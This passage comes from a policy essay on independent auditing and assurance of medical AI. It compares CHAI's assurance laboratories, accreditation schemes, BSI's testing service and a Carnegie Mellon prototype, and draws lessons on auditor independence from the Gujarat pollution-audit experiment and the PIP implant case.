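The group held trial audits to find out whether written procedures work in practice. By 2021 it had published guidance with examples of technical audits of three tools. Trial audits are a sensible way to improve a procedure, but three examples can't show whether two audit teams would reach the same verdict on one product. Oala and colleagues also report that auditors often can't test whether a model fails on a particular type of scanner, because nobody recorded which scanner took each image.

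In September 2022 the focus group approved ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, which officials from the FDA, the MHRA and other regulators helped to write. It suggests that developers record how they chose their datasets, reference labels and settings, and note any departure from the original plan, so that others can trace their steps. It also suggests that developers give users details of the training data and test the model on an independent external dataset. For the riskiest tools, a randomised trial may be appropriate.

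A company that followed this advice would be much easier to audit. But the document is expressly not guidance, a regulatory framework or a policy. No company has to submit to the group's audit procedure, and a bad report would have no automatic consequences. Oala and colleagues list turning audit findings into improvements among the unsolved problems. The framework could have real force if a government appointed an auditor and attached consequences to its reports, for example by refusing to buy products without a report.

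### A national network of laboratories

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in JAMA, Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues (2024) observed that there was plenty of advice on how to evaluate health AI but no national mechanism in the United States for applying it. They proposed a public-private network of assurance laboratories, independent organisations that would test health AI for developers, hospitals or regulators. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

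The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose leaders co-wrote the article, took up the idea on a larger scale. CHAI began in 2021 as an informal group and became a nonprofit in March 2024. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* announced that the laboratories would be at member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 of them to open that year and to publish report cards in a public registry.

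According to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, the laboratories were supposed to measure a model's accuracy, compare its results across groups of patients, simulate its use in a hospital, study how easily staff could use it and keep monitoring it after installation. CHAI would certify the laboratories against ISO 17025, the international standard for competent and impartial testing laboratories. CHAI promised that the results would be public.

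Under this plan, the pneumonia company would have given its software to a laboratory, which would have run it on films the company had never held. The laboratory would not have examined the patient lists or run logs, so it could not have known whether the company's own figures came from a leaky test. A hospital would have had less need to know, because it could have used the laboratory's figures instead. This is the main attraction of independent behavioural testing. A poor report card would have had no legal effect, but the company could have lost customers.

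In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss basic questions the plan had left open: who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay, how poorer hospitals would get the results and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Anderson was meanwhile telling journalists that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. In September, a senior health official in the Biden administration had announced that the government would launch a national network, but Anderson said he did not know what that meant.

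### What became of the laboratories

The first certified partnership opened in late May 2025. Through it, the company BeeKeeperAI offered to test models for chronic heart failure on records from two medical schools, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Its platform runs the developer's model on the patients' records in a secure environment, much like an enclave test. Because Morehouse's patients are diverse, testing on their records could reveal that a model works badly for poorer people or for particular ethnic groups.

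Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that no models were being tested or waiting to be tested at the launch. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, explained that many startups say they have a finished model when they don't, while a company that has begun selling may fear the trouble a second validation could cause. The developer would pay, and the price would depend on the data, the time and the model's complexity. The partnership couldn't tell a hospital how a model would perform on that hospital's own patients.

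CHAI had also dropped the promise of public results. Developers could now decide whether and when to publish their results in CHAI's registry. Selective publication makes a registry much less useful. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 products on 100 diseased cases each, and every product would detect 85% of such cases in the long run. If developers publish only results of 88% or better, about 10 will publish, and their average will be between 89% and 90%. Each result would be reported accurately, but a hospital that relied on them would overestimate all of these products.

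By then, Anderson had largely given up on the original plan. Early in 2025, one of the country's best-resourced hospitals told CHAI it was spending millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. Similar conversations convinced Anderson that doctors and nurses were more interested in monitoring AI after installation than in testing it before purchase. In June, CHAI named four more partners, Signal1, LensAI, ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, which help hospitals manage the AI they already use. Anderson initially described the change as a matter of naming, but later called the laboratory idea a misstep.

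Although hospitals need better monitoring, a monitoring company works for one hospital at a time and produces its evidence after that hospital has bought the product. The company can help staff count missed pneumonias, but it doesn't give the next hospital an independent result to consult before signing a contract. In February 2026, according to Signal1, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) asked its partners to stop calling themselves certified while it rebranded its certification programme.

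### Objections and replies

Critics attacked CHAI before the laboratories could test anything. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to a body that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Two federal officials resigned their non-voting seats on CHAI's board the following month. The venture fund a16z argued that Google, Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and other established organisations would gain control over which AI products reached the market. Others worried that putting the laboratories at academic medical centres could endanger developers' intellectual property.

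The Trump administration took up these complaints in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that CHAI's ties to the Biden administration left it unable to give impartial advice on regulation. They also ruled out taxpayer funding for assurance laboratories. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join in order to compete. He also argued that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors, or to people entangled with them, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

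Anderson replied that CHAI was a convener, not a regulator (OR Manager, 2025). KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) reports that he pointed to the startups and smaller healthcare providers among CHAI's 3,000 members. He also told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had met with officials only at their request. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the op-ed, but Anderson said no healthcare providers had left.

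The complaint about competitors is serious. Duke, Mayo and Stanford all develop AI, and a secure environment that hides the pneumonia company's weights wouldn't stop a rival's laboratory from choosing unusually difficult films. The cartel charge is weaker, because CHAI had no power to keep a product off the market. But its tests could have become compulsory in practice if many large hospitals had refused to buy products without them.

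These objections are more about who runs the laboratories than whether anyone should test the products. Ten months after the op-ed, the FDA asked in its discussion paper on generative AI whether qualified third parties could do some of the testing. A government body would avoid some of the problems. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within HHS. Developers' fees would fund the office, which would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Unlike a CHAI laboratory, it could have legal authority and would answer to Congress, but Congress would first have to pass a law creating it.

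Smaller efforts have continued without a national network. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory to validate models that predict cardiovascular disease. CHAI has turned to other work. In July 2026 it launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).

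CHAI has most recently taken an interest in state sandboxes for supervised trials of new products. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy. The laboratories were meant to supply that proof. A state might have more success than CHAI did because it can temporarily exempt a company from a rule and require it to publish the results in return. The evidence would still come from a few sites, and only from companies that wanted the exemption.

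### Accrediting the organisation

An accreditor examines how an organisation manages AI and does not test each product. The Joint Commission, the best-known American hospital accreditor, sends surveyors to check whether hospitals meet its standards. It has worked with CHAI to issue guidance on AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

Guidance does not bind hospitals. The Joint Commission could have much more influence if it included AI in its accreditation standards, because accreditation is one way for hospitals to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. However, its authority is limited to hospitals, so a surveyor could ask a hospital who is responsible for its pneumonia software and how often it checks the software, but could not demand the training logs from the company that developed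 it.

URAC, another American accreditor, announced a programme for health AI in the second half of 2025, and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, announced a certification scheme around the same time. Fierce Healthcare describes such programmes as a way for providers and developers to align their practices with technical and ethical standards. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes URAC's accreditation from the perspective of an organisation that went through it, and presents the accreditation as a check on how organisations govern AI in their workflows and decisions.

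The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers similar ground for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, including how the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibility and controls its data and suppliers. An outside certification firm reads the procedures and checks whether staff follow them, using interviews and a sample of records. It can refuse the certificate until the organisation corrects any serious failing. The pneumonia company could still sell its product without the certificate if it met the requirements of device law. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* counts the standard among the tools intended mainly for internal governance.

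Such checks can prevent problems. A company that has to record where its data came from is less likely to lose track of a dataset, and a hospital with a complete list of its AI tools is less likely to leave one unmonitored. But a hospital with a committee, a list of 40 tools and a named person responsible for each could pass a governance inspection without anyone knowing how many cases of pneumonia the software misses. An accreditor could narrow this gap with little extra work by asking to see one local test result for every high-risk tool.

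Accrediting developers raises a similar difficulty. The certificate covers how a company works, and the sampled records may come from a different product, so a certified company could still have put the same patients in the training and test sets of the product under review.

### BSI's dataset and algorithm testing

BSI, the British standards organisation, sells an auditing service for medical imaging AI that starts from the data and the model. Roberts (2025) presented it to companies in January in *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry*. BSI is also a notified body, but this service is voluntary and separate from a conformity assessment.

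The client uploads its dataset, its model and its own performance figures. BSI stores the files on secure servers in the EU, runs its tests and then deletes the files. The tests cover data quality, accuracy, robustness and differences between groups, using measures from international standards. BSI can test models that classify images, find objects in them or outline structures. At the end, the client gets a letter confirming the figures, which it can show to customers and investors.

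Roberts gives three examples of how companies might use the service. A startup in Asia seeking investment to enter the EU market could show that its eye software works equally well on Asian and European patients. A company that makes software for detecting irregular heartbeats could check that the software works with noisy signals from different implants. A company that analyses breast tissue could repeat the test whenever it updates its model or a software library.

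Having someone recalculate the figures would catch arithmetic mistakes and could reveal that a small change to a film reverses the result. The main limitation is that the client supplies the dataset. If the pneumonia company uploads a test set that contains patients from its training set, BSI may correctly confirm an inflated AUROC. To rule this out, BSI would also need the training patients' codes and a reason to compare them with those in the test set. It would need the hospitals' help to find out whether the labels were right.

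Clients can also send only the model's predictions. BSI can then recalculate the sensitivity but cannot tell whether the software produced those scores. An engineer could have raised the scores of a few missed pneumonias from 0.3 to 0.8 before sending the file. A hospital that receives a confirmation letter should therefore ask whether BSI ran the model itself and who chose the test cases. Roberts mentions neither a pass mark nor a public register, so a client could apparently keep a disappointing result to itself.

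Roberts presents the service as preparation for the EU AI Act. The claim in the slides that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment overstates the law. The Act makes providers responsible for conformity assessment, and many providers outside medicine may assess their own systems. Most medical AI companies will still need a certificate from a notified body, and a confirmation letter won't replace it.

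### A prototype for third-party assurance

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a procedure that goes much further into how people build a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they separate assurance from auditing. They associate audits with finding fault in a system's results, usually after release. Assurance also covers the process that led to those results, ideally takes place after every stage of development, and gives the developer advice on how to improve. It has four steps:

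1. The assessor identifies the people who lead, design, develop, install and use the system, and those it affects.
2. The assessor interviews them about every stage, from the original purpose to monitoring, and collects the data, source code, models and documentation.
3. For each topic, the assessor grades both the process and the outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
4. The assessor writes a report with recommendations and an overall verdict.

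Separate grades for process and outcome would help in medicine. For example, a company developing an algorithm to detect pneumonia might have three radiologists read every X-ray under careful instructions, yet all three might miss the same faint early cases. The company could then get a high grade for its labelling process and a low one for its labels, whereas an inspector who checked only procedures would record just the high grade.

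The assessor gives one of four overall verdicts, using terms borrowed from financial auditing. The lowest is that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The other three range from failing to meet basic expectations to following best practice. Making inadequate access a verdict is a good idea because it would prevent a company from withholding its run logs and still receiving a respectable grade for everything else.

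The team tried the procedure on two non-medical systems. The first, which a large private company had already retired, tagged business documents. The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The company had built its document tagger partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tagger was feasible. Staff had not consulted the intended users properly, and one participant described the result as something "no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people later in the process but had no way to find out.

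However, the team collected no datasets, performance results or documentation from either system, which it acknowledges as a limitation. The pilots therefore tested the interviews but not the part of the procedure that could reveal data leakage or wrong labels. A real assessor with so little material might have to give the lowest verdict, inadequate access.

Interviews are also less reliable when staff have changed, as they had in both projects. Three different teams had worked on the housing tool. At the pneumonia company, the engineer who split the films may have left, and colleagues may sincerely repeat a mistaken account. This is a good reason to begin early, as the researchers recommend. An assessor who arrived before the labelling could have questioned the rule for uncertain reports before the company applied it to 200,000 films.

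The researchers also interviewed six experts from finance, the car industry and a nonprofit organisation. Most found the procedure complete and easy to learn, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. Three said it would need changes when a company builds on someone else's model, as the maker of the report drafter does. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers conclude that companies currently lack incentives to do so, and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would create such incentives.

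### Testing at each hospital

Some would rather put the effort into testing at each hospital. Shah and colleagues themselves considered local, government and commercial laboratories as alternatives to a national network, as well as help for developers who want to test locally. CHAI always described its laboratories as a supplement to local testing.

Local results matter because hospitals can need very different settings, as they did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. A district hospital also can't tell from a national score how well software will work with its own portable scanner.

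Many hospitals can't test medical AI algorithms themselves. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* warns that requiring every provider to run its own laboratory would put small hospitals at a disadvantage. It also raises ethical concerns about commercial laboratories run by large AI developers. Blum of BeeKeeperAI says independent testing is very hard, if not impossible, for a hospital to do alone, though the company would profit if hospitals agreed.

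Suppose each hospital needs 139 films with pneumonia and 139 without to measure sensitivity and specificity to within about 5 percentage points. At two minutes a film, one radiologist would need about nine hours to label them. Across 500 hospitals, the labeling would take more than 4,600 hours. A hospital that sees ten cases of pneumonia a month would also have to wait 14 months for enough new cases, unless it could use old ones.

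A shared national laboratory could run the large test needed to measure accuracy precisely and compare small groups of patients. Each hospital could then run a much smaller test to check for serious problems on its own equipment. For example, it could collect 50 films with confirmed pneumonia and investigate if the software flags fewer than 40. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test about 1% of the time, while software with a sensitivity of 70% at that hospital would fail about 92% of the time. The test would rarely detect a drop from 90% to 85%, but the national laboratory could not detect that local drop either.

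### Models made in academic medical centres

Gottlieb's proposed framework for academic medical centres addresses hospitals that train their own models, which have no vendor to question and may have no outside assessor. RAPS reports that Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, published the proposal in JAMA Health Forum and wants Congress to enact it. Three experts RAPS consulted supported the plan.

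There are good reasons to treat these models differently. The doctors who use such a model work alongside the people who built it, and the centre can compare the model's output with patients' later outcomes and correct the model without waiting for a supplier. Requiring a full device submission for every model might lead centres to stop building them, or to keep using older methods that nobody has tested either.

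A medical centre that develops an algorithm for its own use has both a developer's pride in the product and a hospital's interest in using it. A review conducted only by a committee of its own staff is a first-party audit, even if the members are distinguished. Congress could require an outside reviewer, whose work would be unusually easy because the centre holds the films, medical records, patient codes, source code and run logs. In a day, the reviewer could compare the training and test patients and trace a sample of labels back to the records. No company would have to reveal its secrets to a competitor, though the reviewer would still need permission to see patients' records.

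Such a framework would also need to distinguish clearly between models used in-house and models shared with other hospitals. When a university hospital gives its pneumonia model to a small rural hospital, the new users don't work alongside the engineers who built it, and their patients may be quite different. The rural hospital therefore needs much the same evidence as it would from a commercial vendor.

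### Which schemes reach the training

Under most of these schemes, assessors examine either the organisation or the finished model. The Carnegie Mellon procedure is the clearest exception because the assessor collects the training data and source code, but the researchers did not do this in their pilots.

| Scheme | What the assessor mainly examines | Does the assessor check the training itself? | What people have done so far |
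|---|---|---|---|
| ITU and WHO audit framework | Technical performance, clinical usefulness and compliance | Partly, through a life-cycle checklist and data checks | Examples of technical audits of three tools; a demonstration platform |
| CHAI's planned laboratories | The model's behaviour on independent data | No | CHAI abandoned the national network |
| BeeKeeperAI with Mount Sinai and Morehouse | The model's behaviour on the two institutions' records | No | Opened in May 2025 with no models in testing |
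| Joint Commission with CHAI | How hospitals use AI | No | Issued guidance |
| URAC accreditation | How an organisation governs AI | Governance is the focus, not a model's training | Accredited at least one organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The management system | Procedures and perhaps a sample of records | Certification is available |
| BSI's testing service | The client's dataset and its model or predictions | No; it verifies performance figures | Offered to imaging companies |
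| Carnegie Mellon prototype | Process and outcomes at every stage | Yes in the design, but not in the pilots | Two pilots outside medicine and six expert interviews |
| Local validation | The model's behaviour on the hospital's own patients | No | Some hospitals do it, including Michigan's |
| Gottlieb's framework | Models made and used in academic medical centres | Depends on what Congress enacts | A proposal only |

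## Who pays the auditor and what keeps the auditor independent

Most of the assessors described so far charge the companies they assess. The pneumonia company chooses and pays its notified body, and can take its next product to a different one. BSI's testing service and the private reviewers in the FDA's programme work on similar terms. This arrangement can affect results even without bribery, because a reviewer who finds the same patients in the training and test sets risks losing a customer, and skipping that check saves a morning's work.

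*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on this conflict from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

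The client may also set the scope of the audit. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no better than an internal one if the client picks the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope, and little is required once the audit is finished.

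An auditor can depend on a company for access too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators of leading AI companies need the companies' goodwill to see the next model, which may tempt the evaluators to soften their findings. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible arrangements, from a few evaluators who work inside a company and see a lot to many outsiders who are more independent but see less.

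### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different arrangements make auditors more honest comes from factory pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

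The audit system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

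The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
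- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates in chimney gases, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

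The plants responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants strongly affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it unless it was far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk of such penalties.

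Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise it. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

According to 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and included them in a revised scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price for the audit. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules in August 2025 that extend random assignment nationwide but leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, so companies may still choose the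 auditor in some cases.

### What carries over to medical AI

European authorities could copy much of this design by assigning each product at random to a notified body qualified to assess it, fixing the fee by type of product, and having a second team repeat some of the checks.

Repeating a check would in some ways be easier for medical AI than for pollution audits in Gujarat. A frozen model and a list of patient codes stay the same, whereas a plant's pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings. If a reviewer reports that the pneumonia company's training and test sets share no patients and a second team finds 400 patients in both, the reviewer either made a mistake or never compared the lists. Labels are harder to recheck because two careful panels of radiologists will disagree about some films.

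Even occasional rechecks would put a careless reviewer at risk of being caught. Suppose a reviewer skips the patient comparison for three of the ten products it handles each year. If a second team has a 20% chance of rechecking each product, it has a 49% chance of catching at least one skipped comparison in the first year and a 74% chance within two years.

Random assignment would be harder for medical AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms all took the same standard measurements in the first year of the experiment. There may be few notified bodies qualified to assess a particular kind of medical AI, and a new reviewer needs time to understand how the company built its model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where they need to learn a client's business. They also say that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their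 reputations, but they think American experience shows that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

The 29% figure comes from one badly functioning market and doesn't show how often notified bodies get things wrong. AI companies also may not respond as the plants did, because the plants' response depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. If an audit finds problems and nothing happens, an AI company has little reason to retrain its model.

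### The PIP breast implants

In 2010, the French authorities exposed Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the company whose industrial-silicone breast implants prompted the MDR. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. Under the EU directive in force at the time, TÜV Rheinland had to examine the implants' design file, inspect the factory and return periodically. It could also arrive unannounced, test products and demand any information it needed.

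According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed four years later, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough if nothing looked suspicious.

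The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with the appeal court about the purpose of certification, ruling that notified bodies are there to protect patients. But it found that they have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They must take all necessary steps only if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the rules. The court left the conditions under which patients can claim compensation to national law, and national courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

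A duty to act on evidence of wrongdoing gives little protection if nobody has to look for that evidence, so the MDR made some of the optional checks compulsory. On unannounced visits, notified bodies must test a sample of the products or a sample from the production line. For class III devices, they must also, where appropriate, check that the amount of material the company bought or made matches the number of devices it produced. The same lead auditor generally may not audit a company for more than three years in a row.

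These rules suit silicone implants better than software. For an AI product, the auditor could compare hashes instead of testing an implant, and check the training log against computing bills instead of silicone invoices. The AI Act will let notified bodies examine the training data, but TÜV Rheinland also had the powers it needed to uncover the fraud at PIP and did not. The EU could reduce the risk of a similar failure by requiring every notified body to compare the patient lists and have a sample of films relabelled.

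### Comparing the remedies

Raji and colleagues reviewed studies of several other safeguards. The difficulties in the last column are specific to medical AI:

| Safeguard | Experience in other fields | Difficulty in medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation and training | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code; training and peer review made them more consistent | A competent auditor may still avoid giving a client bad news, as certified auditors did in Gujarat |
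| Changing auditors regularly | Mixed results in finance; a new auditor takes a fresh look but knows the client less well | Learning how a company built its model takes time |
| Unannounced visits | They gave better information about care in nursing homes, while announced visits may be better for finding organisational problems | The auditor may need an engineer who happens to be away that day |
| A ban on selling other services to clients | Financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them | A small audit firm may need its consulting income to survive |
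| Inspection of the auditors | In American finance, it pushed weaker auditors out of the market | The inspectors need the same scarce skills as the auditors |

Taking the choice of auditor away from the company probably matters more than changing who pays. If a central fund paid the fee but the company still chose the auditor, lenient auditors would get more work. If an authority assigned the auditor but let the two sides negotiate the price, the company could push the fee below the cost of a proper audit. Under Gujarat's current scheme, the plants pay but can't choose the auditor or the price, which avoids both problems.

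If companies continue to choose their auditors, an auditor should at least not depend on one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the point at which a client threatens an auditor's independence. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, so a new firm specialising in medical AI would start above either limit. Brundage and colleagues also list insurers, customers, industry-wide levies and funds run by regulators as possible sources of payment, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate estimates of risk, but they lose money only when someone makes a claim, and a patient whose pneumonia the software missed may never learn that software was involved.

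The threat of a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to look harder. But if a notified body had to pay for every harm that a certified product caused, it would probably charge much more or refuse unfamiliar products. It would be more reasonable to make it liable for skipping a required check, such as comparing the patient lists, when that check would have revealed the fault.

Raji and colleagues want auditors to register every result and publish at least a summary, so that a company can't hide an unfavourable report. A register would also help hospitals spot an auditor who never fails anyone. Disclosure alone has a mixed record. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules after inspectors had to publish their results, but other schemes had no effect, and some restaurant grades became inflated.

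The American board that oversees financial auditors keeps some of its criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to cooperate, but it should not cover a fault that is already affecting patients. If the pneumonia software misses disease on films from one type of scanner, hospitals with that scanner need to know immediately.

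### Testing without permission

Some of the most useful evidence about algorithms has come from people no company hired, and they often take legal risks to gather it. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a demand to stop, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. In the United States, researchers have also campaigned against the use of anti-hacking law to block studies that collect data from websites automatically.

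A safe harbour would protect researchers from such lawsuits and prosecutions if they met certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided researchers follow established practices and someone remains liable for any harm. Raji and colleagues suggest professional standards could define when auditors are immune. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or ignored privacy rules would lose their credentials. Raji and colleagues also want journalists, law firms and public interest groups to have access as well as academics, because academics may choose questions for their novelty rather than their importance to the people affected.

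A safe harbour could let a hospital run the pneumonia software on past films and publish the results even if the licence forbids it. Reasonable conditions would be that the hospital has the right to use the films, does not copy the model, keeps the test separate from patient care and gives the company time to comment before publication.

A safe harbour would help outside researchers less in medicine than in social media. Anyone can open an Instagram account, but the pneumonia software runs inside hospitals that have paid for it. A researcher protected from lawsuits would still need a hospital willing to run the test and lawful access to patients' films. A right to obtain a test copy would help researchers more. Raji and colleagues mention one way to provide it. In the American government's tests of facial recognition, companies run their models through a special interface and don't have to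 hand them over.

### Small developers and scarce auditors

Audits are easier for large companies to afford. If a proper audit costs $60,000, that is 6% of annual sales for a company that sells $1 million of software and 0.12% for one that sells $50 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that small AI companies might give up on launching a product if they cannot manage even a basic audit.

A levy on sales would spread the cost of audits. If 90 companies with sales of $1 million and ten with sales of $50 million each needed one $60,000 audit, the total would be $6 million, or about 1% of their combined sales. The small companies would pay about $10,000 each and the large ones about $508,000. The large companies would object to paying more than eight times the cost of their own audits, so a workable levy would probably need a cap or some public money.

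Regulators could also save money by auditing some products more thoroughly than others. Raji and colleagues suggest using a national system of incident reports to choose which algorithms to audit, and cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But an algorithm can miss a pneumonia without anyone noticing, so regulators should also select some products at random.

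Even with enough money, auditors would be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Medical audits also require people who understand the disease, the scanners and how hospitals record diagnoses. Many people who know both medicine and machine learning work for AI companies or academic centres that develop their own models, so they may have a conflict of interest.

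If each of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised needed 30 working days of an auditor's time every three years, the work would need only about 66 full-time auditors, not counting the radiologists who reread films. Specialists can divide the work. A data engineer can compare patient lists and run logs, radiologists can check labels, and a statistician can decide how many cases to test. One person with a good grasp of both fields then has to put the findings together and take responsibility for the report.

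Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a lead auditor with no direct financial stake in the company coordinates specialist subcontractors. Someone who recently left an AI company could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to sign their findings, partly to discourage them from simply endorsing work done by a less independent subcontractor.
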